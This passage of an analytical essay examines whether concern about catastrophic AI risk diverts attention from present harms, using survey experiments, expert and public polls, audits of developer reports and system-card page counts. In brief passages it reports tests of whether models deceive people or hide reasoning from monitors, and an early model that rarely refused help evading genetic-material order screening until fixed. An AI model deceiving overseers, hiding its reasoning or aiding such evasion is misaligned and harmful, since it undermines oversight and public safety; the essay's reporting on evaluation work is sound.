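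Participants then rated possible effects of AI in up to three ways: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. In the first experiment, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans gave only the first rating. In the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons gave the other two. In the third, in June, 4,800 Americans gave all three. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards.

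The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Ratings of AI's ability to cause one rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a full point. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of *present harms*, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
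|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's ability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
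| Impact if they happened | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines made no difference. It needs adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and if all 69 were false, testing them at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives.

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of them is statistically significant. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in May, which just misses the 5% threshold after adjustment (P = 0.051). The larger June experiment did not reproduce the fall, which is a better reason to doubt it than the missed threshold, since 0.051 is hardly different from 0.049. June's P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of 0.42 would be hard to reconcile with that result.

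However, the two experiments differed. In May, half the participants were British and each participant rated one randomly chosen present harm, whereas participants in June rated all of them. Someone who has just read about human extinction may also give biased hiring a lower score by comparison, without caring any less about it. The experiments cannot separate these explanations.

In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps many participants gave high scores to every serious harm, which left little room on a ten-point scale to rate extinction above misinformation.

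Reading five catastrophe headlines in one sitting did not consistently lower concern about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the diversion claim, in which people have a fixed amount of concern and worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of exposure. By February 2024 the control group had already lived through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, so the experiments measured the effect of slightly more catastrophe coverage, not the effect of all of it.

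Rating scales also don't require trade-offs. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between the two. The experiments did not involve officials, funders or the people who plan a developer's tests, and researchers know little about how such people respond. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of what US policymakers think about AI. That earlier study surveyed 690 local officials and asked mainly about adopting technology such as autonomous vehicles.

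Hoes's comments to her university's press office were more cautious than the title of her article. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. Some people on the safety side have gone much further. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments roughly support that conclusion, but only for newspaper readers over an afternoon.

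### Which messages move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people four messages at a time, chosen at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message three or four times on average.

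Forcing people to choose avoids the problem with rating scales, because people can't rank everything first. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and Trippenbach and colleagues think current worries about global security may have raised that score. Inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

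One bad message accounted for much of the mental health result. It read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and without it the theme would have scored about average. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could lower its score a lot, and the low score for existential risk could partly reflect how its messages were written. But that low score also fits other evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through all the famous open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

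Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations, think the danger of extinction is real, and want the public to demand regulation. They advise people who share their fear to talk about jobs and children instead. A safety campaign that followed this advice would draw attention to some present harms, the opposite of what the diversion claim predicts.

The results are not especially encouraging for ethics researchers either. Messages about inequality did worse than messages about weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination wasn't one of the six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that stories of AI bias can seem as remote from daily life as human extinction does. The method only scores messages relative to one another, so it doesn't measure how many people any message would persuade or get to sign something. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their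 jobs but rarely saw the danger to them as a political issue, and they tended to think retraining was their own responsibility.

### What experts put first

Two large surveys of experts seem at first to contradict each other. Weapons and dangerous capabilities rank near the top in one, while only 3% of researchers in the other name existential risk as their main worry.

The first study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according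 to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Each risk's average severity could therefore range from 1 to 5.

In a scenario where organisations and governments add no new safeguards, three risks tied for the highest score, 3.49: AI with dangerous capabilities, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and competition that leads developers or states to cut corners. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44, but these gaps are too small for the order to mean much. Discrimination was not in the top five.

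Loss of control falls under more than one heading. The closest is "AI misalignment", meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. It missed the top five as well, but experts gave it roughly a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, compared with 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming sensible and affordable safeguards, their estimates fell to 9% and 12%. Loss of control also falls partly under "dangerous capabilities", which Saeri and colleagues defined to include deception and an AI system's ability to spread copies of itself.

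Those percentages are alarming, but "catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. A very expensive wave of cybercrime would qualify even if it killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments in which participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but those forecasts were for a far worse event, with around 800 million deaths. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

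A scale that runs up to mass death probably works better for weapons than for discrimination. A biased hiring program harms applicants one at a time, so an expert has no single event to picture. The scale did include unequal treatment and civil rights, but Saeri and colleagues concede that its thresholds may be easier to imagine for security threats than for gradual social change.

They also asked all the experts which three of the 24 risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks again came first, with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. Discrimination was again outside the top five, which suggests that the severity scale wasn't the only reason it ranked low. The change of question did affect other risks, such as overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth on this list but only twentieth for severity.

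The experts agreed only weakly on the most popular choice. Nearly three-quarters of them left it out, though it was picked about twice as often as the 12.5% expected if they had chosen at random. Saeri and colleagues asked only about danger, but somebody setting a testing budget also needs to know which risks would be easiest to reduce.

The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London (UCL). The team invited almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked one open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", then read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into about 50 categories, sometimes putting one answer in two or three.

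| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a corrective to the safety field's focus on speculative, long-term risks. It is a fair reply to anyone who claims that most AI researchers lie awake thinking about extinction. But bias got only 4.5%, a difference of about 40 people. Anyone who uses this survey to argue that tests for catastrophe are a low priority would have to accept nearly the same conclusion about tests for bias. (Women were twice as likely as men to name bias, 8% against 4%.)

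The categories also don't match the two sides of the dispute about testing. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons is a test for malicious use, the largest category in the table. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, notes that few people who worried about misuse described a specific case, so nobody can tell how many had weapons in mind. She did most of the sorting herself and says it involved subjective judgement. She also writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Adding "alignment and control" to "existential risk" gives at most 7.4%, about the same as jobs.

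Another complaint is about the low response rate. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends that organisation's own survey of AI researchers, gives the UCL survey a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everybody who started the questionnaire. The responses they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited. If researchers who worry about extinction were unusually likely or unlikely to reply, the 3% could be some way off in either direction. The answers are also more than two years old.

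In 2023, AI Impacts had asked 2,778 researchers a very different question, which was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Half of them answered 5% or more. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar criticism. Asking for a number does encourage people to give one, even if they have never thought about the question before.

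The two results are compatible. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, perhaps because misinformation is certain or has already affected somebody the researcher knows. The UCL question measures which concerns come to mind first, and the AI Impacts question measures what people say about extinction when asked about it, but neither measures whether they think anyone should test for extinction risk.

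### What the public fears and what it puts first

Polls of the American public differ just as widely. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all of them, but the size of the gap depended on the answer options. When the Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% took that option and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 34% chose good.

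Survey results vary even more on the end of humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern, while The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) asked how likely extinction was and which issues mattered most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compiles two older polls that used the wording of the 2023 extinction statement.

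| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | US adults, September 2026 | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 3,008 US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% said it was likely |
| What are your top two issues? | The same 3,008 voters | 6% named AI |
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | 1,001 US voters, July 2023 | 70% agreed |
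| The same statement | 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | About 40% agreed |

Adding the two answers in the first row gives the widely reported 73%. The question is easy to say yes to, since it is only about concern and contains both "could" and "potentially". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned. Roser takes the result to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That seems right, though believing there is a risk is much weaker than believing that extinction will happen.

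News headlines can blur the difference further. On 16 September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), published the same day and apparently about the same poll, used "fear" in its headline instead of "see risk".

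The second and third rows are the most useful pair in the table because they come from the same people. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues, while only about 2% thought it likely and did name it. The Argument's headline says these voters don't care, but its director of political data, Lakshya Jain, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. Some may also think a government can do nothing about it. Whatever the reason, few voters who believe a catastrophe is likely seem to make AI a top priority, so that belief can't have displaced many of their other priorities.

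YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. This change could help test whether worry about extinction displaces worry about discrimination over a longer period than an experiment can cover. If it does, the liberals who became more afraid of extinction should have become less concerned about discrimination. Testing that would require a survey that asked the same people both questions every year.

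How pollsters recruit respondents also affects the results. Roser left out polls of people who sign up online to answer surveys, because the results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. This weakens their finding that people in general consider present harms more likely than catastrophe, but it does little to undermine their comparison between groups, because participants were randomly assigned headlines to read.

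Commenting for Quinnipiac University on its September poll, which dialed random telephone numbers, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill said Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others" than about future AI threatening humanity. That fear covers both a classmate who makes a fake nude and a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen, but only the second is a matter for a dangerous capability evaluation. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll had found that 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, a worry that neither present-harm tests nor dangerous capability evaluations measure.

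A cheap test for an unlikely disaster can be worth having even if nobody ranks that disaster first, though critics sometimes treat a low ranking for extinction as a reason to spend less on testing for it. Most people would want a smoke alarm, for example, even though few would name a house fire as their greatest worry. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is much easier to agree with than the claim that such a risk is one's greatest worry. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which could require tests for bias as well as weapons.

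Researchers would learn more by asking respondents how they would divide a developer's 100 days of pre-release testing among biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, bias and privacy. Respondents would then have to make the trade-off that the diversion claim is about. Researchers could also show half of them catastrophe headlines first and see whether that changed their answers. It would be even better to ask the people who plan the tests.

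## Audits of what AI developers test and publish

Researchers have rarely surveyed the people who plan developers' tests, but anyone can read what developers publish. In the largest audit of that material, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that 54 developers released with their models, along with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They also interviewed ten people who build or test models.

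Two earlier reviews, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues in 2023 and Maribeth Rauh and colleagues in 2024, looked at which safety tests existed. They found large gaps, especially in tests for images and sound and tests of how people use a model. Reuel and colleagues examined what each developer had reported about each model, which bears more directly on what developers prioritize.

### How the audit scored reports

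Sixteen volunteers with a background in AI research scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. The examples in this table are invented.

| Score | What earns it | Example for bias |
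|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention, or only a generic one | The report never brings up bias |
| 1 | A vague mention of testing | "We checked the model for bias" |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | "The model scored 91% on a standard bias test" |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand or repeat the test | The same score, plus the questions, the groups covered and what the test misses |

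The rule was looser for energy and money. A developer could get a 1 by naming its chips and saying how long they ran, because a reader could estimate both from that.

The scoring was fairly reliable. When two volunteers separately scored the same 390 items, they agreed exactly on 85% of them and differed by more than a point on less than 4%. But the scores measure how fully developers describe their tests, so a bad test still gets a 3 if it is described thoroughly, and a developer that tests carefully for bias but publishes nothing gets a 0.

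### What developers leave out

The main result is that developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports 2.64. The gap is real, but roughly half of it comes from subjects that developers skipped altogether. A developer's report gets a zero for every subject it omits, while an outside paper on hate speech gets no zero for omitting carbon emissions. Of the 1,302 scores for the release reports (186 reports times seven subjects), 873 were zeros. Without those zeros, the developers averaged about 1.7.

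Reuel and colleagues give 0.77 as the average for developers and also for universities' release reports, which seems to be a coincidence. Companies' release reports averaged 0.56, the same as all 186 together. The higher figure for developers probably includes 191 scores for results they published after release, which tended to be more detailed. Those results can come too late to help people choose a model, as when OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing it.

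| Subject | Release reports with anything on it | Average score, all 186 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.91 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 0.54 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 0.66 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 0.72 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 0.70 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.28 |
| Working conditions | 8% | 0.12 |

Working conditions came last, with only 15 reports mentioning them. Outsiders can't make up for this, since only the developer and its contractors know how many people labelled the data, where they live and what they earn. The audit found no outside results on the subject, so although Reuel and colleagues write that developers reported less than outsiders on all seven subjects, their statistical appendix supports this for only six. By contrast, anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, and outsiders did so often and in detail.

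### The decline since 2022

Reporting on bias and the environment has become thinner. These yearly averages are calculated from the quarterly ones that Reuel and colleagues published.

| Year of release | Reports | Bias | Environment | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

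The overall average reached a low of 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the third. Over the same two quarters, the average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, while the average for the environment fell from 0.27 to 0.18. The overall rebound is weak evidence of a lasting change, because the audit has no data after the third quarter and only 11 models came out in that quarter, so two or three unusually thorough reports could account for most of the increase.

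The longer decline could also partly reflect a change in who releases models. Chinese developers averaged 0.31 and American ones 0.72, so a larger share of Chinese models would lower the average even if no company changed its practices. Comparing each company with its own past avoids this problem. Meta, for example, gave detailed bias results for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely in its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines.

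Companies have also become more secretive in general, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores them out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power. Part of the fall reflects changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* points out that in 2025 the index changed its original criteria for the first time and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But the new criteria seem unlikely to explain all of the drop at Meta, which was scored in both years and went from 60 to 31.

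General secrecy would explain some of the decline in social impact reporting even if tests for catastrophic capabilities had no effect on it. For instance, outsiders can't estimate a model's emissions without knowing how much computing power the company used, and a company that wants to hide its computing power from competitors will hide its emissions too.

### What developers' staff blamed

Reuel and colleagues' interviewees gave several reasons for the decline. A model designer at an American company said that bias gets reasonable consideration but that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another interviewee said that companies have stopped reporting environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. A university researcher said that bias depends so heavily on context that no proper tests for it exist. This complaint is common but exaggerated. The model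 designer also said that companies often run an evaluation only if it helps sell the product, affects business metrics or is required by regulators.

This last reason explains why sensitive content did best. A chatbot that produces racist abuse makes the news and drives away business customers, whereas one that works slightly worse in Swahili probably doesn't.

The political explanation is plausible for 2025, when Britain's official testers also dropped bias from their remit. It fits the earlier figures less well, because the average score for bias fell from 0.91 in the first half of 2024 to 0.32 in the second half, before the change of government in Washington. Companies may have anticipated that change, or a different mix of developers may have released models in those months.

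No interviewee blamed biological-weapons or hacking tests in the published answers, but this is only weak evidence against the diversion claim. Reuel and colleagues found their ten interviewees through professional contacts and showed them the charts before asking for explanations. Their interview guide had no question about competition from other kinds of test, and a general question about time and resources might not have prompted anyone to mention such competition.

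### Space for each kind of test in system cards

The audit also can't show directly whether tests for catastrophic capabilities replaced tests for present harms, because it measured only the present-harm tests. Reuel and colleagues surveyed joint reports by developers and outside safety testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR, but left those reports out of the data because subjects like biosecurity were outside the study's scope. They didn't score the developers' own tests for catastrophic capabilities either.

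System cards include tests for both present harms and catastrophic capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has a detailed table of contents, so readers can count the pages from one heading to the next.

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 |
| Hacking, including safeguards | 14 |
| Autonomy and automated AI research | 9 |
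| Harmful requests in general | 5 |
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 4 |
| Political bias and elections | 4 |
| Social bias | 3 |
| Performance in different languages | 2 |
| Child safety | 2 |

The first three rows total 39 pages. The rows on social bias and performance in different languages, which are closest to what ethics researchers usually mean by a social impact evaluation, total 5 pages, so the ratio is almost eight to one. But suicide and child abuse are also present harms, and counting all of the last six rows gives 20 pages and a ratio of about two to one. The choice of which rows to add up can therefore make either side look good.

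The three pages on social bias cover one test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The model reads short stories about two people, such as an old man and a young one, and has to answer which of them was bad with computers. If the story doesn't say, the right answer is that nobody can tell, but a biased model tends to pick the old man. This is a decent test of stereotypes, though it can't show whether a company that uses the model to sort job applications will reject more women.

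No heading in the contents covers privacy or energy use. The people who label data get one paragraph, in which Anthropic says it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces, but doesn't say how many people do this work, where they are or what they earn. This disclosure would probably score a 1 on the audit's scale. The model's apparent wellbeing gets 27 pages, which will probably bother readers who think AI companies neglect the people their products affect.

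Anthropic also reports the results differently. In the executive summary, it concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, but can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. That conclusion determines which safeguards the company uses. The summary mentions bias only in a list of things the company tested, and gives no result. A critic could reasonably care more about this than about the page counts, because a test with no threshold is easy to ignore.

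Pages are a crude measure of effort. A biology section may be long because the tests are hard to interpret or because the company wants to justify releasing the model anyway. A bias benchmark needs less explanation, since other developers have used it for years. (A newer model has since replaced these two, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the new card section by section, and the sections come in the same order.)

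OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, has a different order, with 70 pages before the section on catastrophic capabilities. About 51 of those pages cover whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives people or hides its reasoning from monitors. Six cover harmful requests and images, and two cover health. No heading in the 70 pages mentions bias, privacy or energy, though one of the image tests covers hate.

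Two of the six pages on harmful requests are about users under 18. OpenAI tested the new model on difficult conversations, many based on real ones, about self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, age-restricted goods and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The model did better than its predecessor on all six. The company warns that these scores don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use, because it chose hard cases for the test.

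These are serious tests for present harms, and some of what they measure, such as emotional reliance, falls outside the audit's seven subjects. They are also the tests we would expect from the model designer's account. After newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots in 2025, a company had commercial and legal reasons to test for self-harm that it didn't have for testing, for example, whether its model gives worse answers to people who write in dialect.

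OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) moves the assessment of catastrophic capabilities up, placing it right after the safety overview and two sections on how the company trained the model and used it internally. The new order may reflect the company's priorities, or it may just be more convenient for a card about an upgrade.

Google DeepMind puts its full results on severe risks in separate safety reports and only a summary in the model card, so counting pages in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) would understate how much it tests for catastrophic risks. In the separate report for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, the company explains that it uses published research, case studies and surveys of experts to choose which CBRN scenarios to worry about. It concedes that its estimates of harm are "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data", which supports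 critics who favour present harms because those are easier to measure.

Outside testers can get a lot of access when the subject is biology. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group received OpenAI's model on 26 October, three weeks before its release, including a version without any biological safeguards. One test asked the model for help evading the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. An early version rarely refused when OpenAI's separate filters were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time.

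In that case, an outsider found a problem and the developer fixed it before the public got the model, which is how testing is supposed to work. The outside studies in the audit, most of which concern bias, hate speech or unequal performance, all appeared after release, when a developer can still change the model but people are already using it.

### What would show displacement

If testing for catastrophe crowded out work on present harms, we might expect companies that do a lot of that testing to do less about present harms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies from A to F. "Risk assessment" covers how well a company tests for serious dangers, and "current harms" covers roughly how well it handles present ones. The last column gives each company's average in the audit by Reuel and colleagues, which covers releases up to September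 2025.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Audit average (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 0.51 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 0.74 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 1.30 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | 1.18 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | 0.29 |
| Alibaba | F | C- | 0.33 |
| xAI | D- | F | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | 0.77 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.32 |

The three companies with the best grades for risk assessment also have the best grades for current harms. This is weak evidence against displacement, because a rich and cautious company can do more of everything. Anthropic might have earned an A on current harms if it had spent less on biology. The companies at the bottom of the table provide stronger evidence. Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral said very little about social impacts at release and also failed on risk assessment, so a focus on testing for biological weapons can't explain their silence on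 bias.

The last two columns don't match well. Anthropic has the best grade for current harms but a lower audit average than DeepSeek, partly because DeepSeek disclosed more about what its models cost to train. Meta's unusually full reporting of emissions raised its audit average considerably. The index also covers matters that the audit left out. The Future of Life Institute says its reviewers flagged the industry's turn to military work as an emerging current harm, but none of the audit's seven subjects would cover a model that helps an army choose the wrong target. The institute campaigns against catastrophic risks, so it is not a neutral judge.

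The timing gives the diversion claim mixed support. In Reuel and colleagues' quarterly averages, most of the fall in environmental reporting came by the third quarter of 2023, with the score dropping from 1.43 at the end of 2022 to 0.50. Tests for catastrophic capabilities hardly existed yet, so the race to compete with ChatGPT was a likelier cause. Reuel and colleagues date the significant fall to the period after that quarter, about when the first safety frameworks appeared, which would fit the diversion claim better. The claim also fits the timing better on bias, where the sharpest fall came in the second half of 2024, after several large developers had started testing for catastrophic capabilities in earnest.

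A better study would also score the biology and hacking sections of the same 186 reports from 0 to 3 and follow each developer over time, which is possible because Reuel and colleagues have published their data. Suppose the bias score fell from 1.5 to 0.9 for developers who added biology tests, and from 1.0 to 0.5 for those who added none. The first group's score would have fallen by only 0.1 more than the second's, and only that difference would be left for the biology tests to explain. If the second group's score hadn't fallen at all, the diversion claim would look much stronger.

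Even then there would be room for doubt, because developers that add biology tests tend to have the most capable models, the most lawyers and the most to lose from an embarrassing result, and any of those could make them publish less about bias. Apart from a developer's budgets, the most direct evidence would be its plan for a release and the reasons its staff gave for dropping any test. Those reasons could help distinguish displacement, such as dropping a privacy test because the biology team needed the same engineers, from other causes, such as disagreement about how to measure privacy.

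## Counts of papers, funding and staff

Outsiders rarely see how a company divides its testing budget, but governments and foundations publish many of their budgets and grants, and researchers publish papers. If worry about catastrophe has diverted resources from present harms, some of the loss should be visible in those records.

### Before and after the spring of 2023

In December 2023, an AI governance researcher who leaned towards the safety side made one of the first attempts to check whether concern about AI catastrophe was drawing attention away from present harms. People on both sides had been asserting an answer for months without looking for evidence. The researcher examined government policy, Google searches, the Twitter followings of well-known ethics researchers, and grants, mostly comparing the months before and after the pause letter and the extinction statement put catastrophe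 in the news. The researcher also examined whether climate change had drawn attention away from older environmental problems such as air pollution, but reached no firm answer.

Most of these indicators count against the claim that concern about catastrophic AI risks diverts attention from present harms. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Of 14 search topics, from "algorithmic bias" to Gebru's name, 11 attracted more searches after the wave of catastrophe coverage than between the release of ChatGPT and that wave. Whittaker and Bender gained followers in sudden jumps at about the same time. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021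 grant.

The Bletchley summit was an exception. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms. That may be right, but with only four roundtables, spending more time on catastrophic risks left less for present harms.

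Comparing searches before and after can mislead because ChatGPT had made people more interested in almost everything to do with AI. If searches for algorithmic bias rose by 10% but would have risen by 30% without the interest in catastrophe, that interest did draw attention away from bias, even though the comparison would show an increase. The researcher tried to correct for this by estimating how searches on each topic varied with searches about existential risk when general interest in AI stayed the same. Only four of the 14 estimates were clearly different from zero. More interest in existential risk went with fewer searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics", and with more for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League.

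Even these four may not mean much. The method assumes that nothing else, such as a lawsuit or a popular interview, drove both kinds of search at once. It also produced the implausible estimate that attention to existential risk slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher. Foundations often take months to decide on grants, so Ford may have largely settled on its August grant before AI catastrophe was in the news. The 2023 evidence rules out a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms, but not a slow loss, which would have taken longer to appear.

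### What company and university researchers study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) covered a longer period in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They kept those whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "risk", then had an OpenAI model judge which were about making AI safer or more reliable. That left 1,178 papers, and a model put each into exactly one of eight categories.

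The companies concentrated on testing and on *alignment*, which means getting models to behave as people intend. Strauss and colleagues conclude that research on ethics and bias now gets attention only from academics. They also report that 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers deal with high-risk uses and effects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, not just their safety research. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for jointly written papers between institutions, which gave the companies 1,527 papers. Of these, 67 were about high-risk areas and about 255 counted as safety research. If all 67 had been safety papers, they would have made up 26% of the companies' safety research. The real share must be lower, because most of the papers on medicine and finance were not classed as safety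 research.

The figure also depends on a list of keywords. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so a study of how chatbots advise Black patients could easily have been missed. None of the listed keywords refers to race, sex or privacy. The 4% is therefore decent evidence that companies publish little on topics such as misinformation, but nearly useless as a measure of research on discrimination.

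Strauss and colleagues put each paper in only one category, and they defined alignment to include making a model harmless to its users. They could therefore have counted a method for stopping a chatbot from insulting minorities under alignment instead of under ethics and bias. They did put several papers on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter people, under alignment. Anyone who treats the whole alignment category as work on catastrophe will greatly overestimate how much work companies do on catastrophe.

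Strauss and colleagues blame the pattern on commercial incentives and on "x-risk" ideology, but they don't test either explanation, and the two would often produce the same papers. A company that wants a more obedient product and a company that fears losing control of its models will both pay for alignment research. There is also some sign that companies and universities published less of *everything* in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back from competitors. (One of the study's funders, the Omidyar Network, also pays for work on present harms.)

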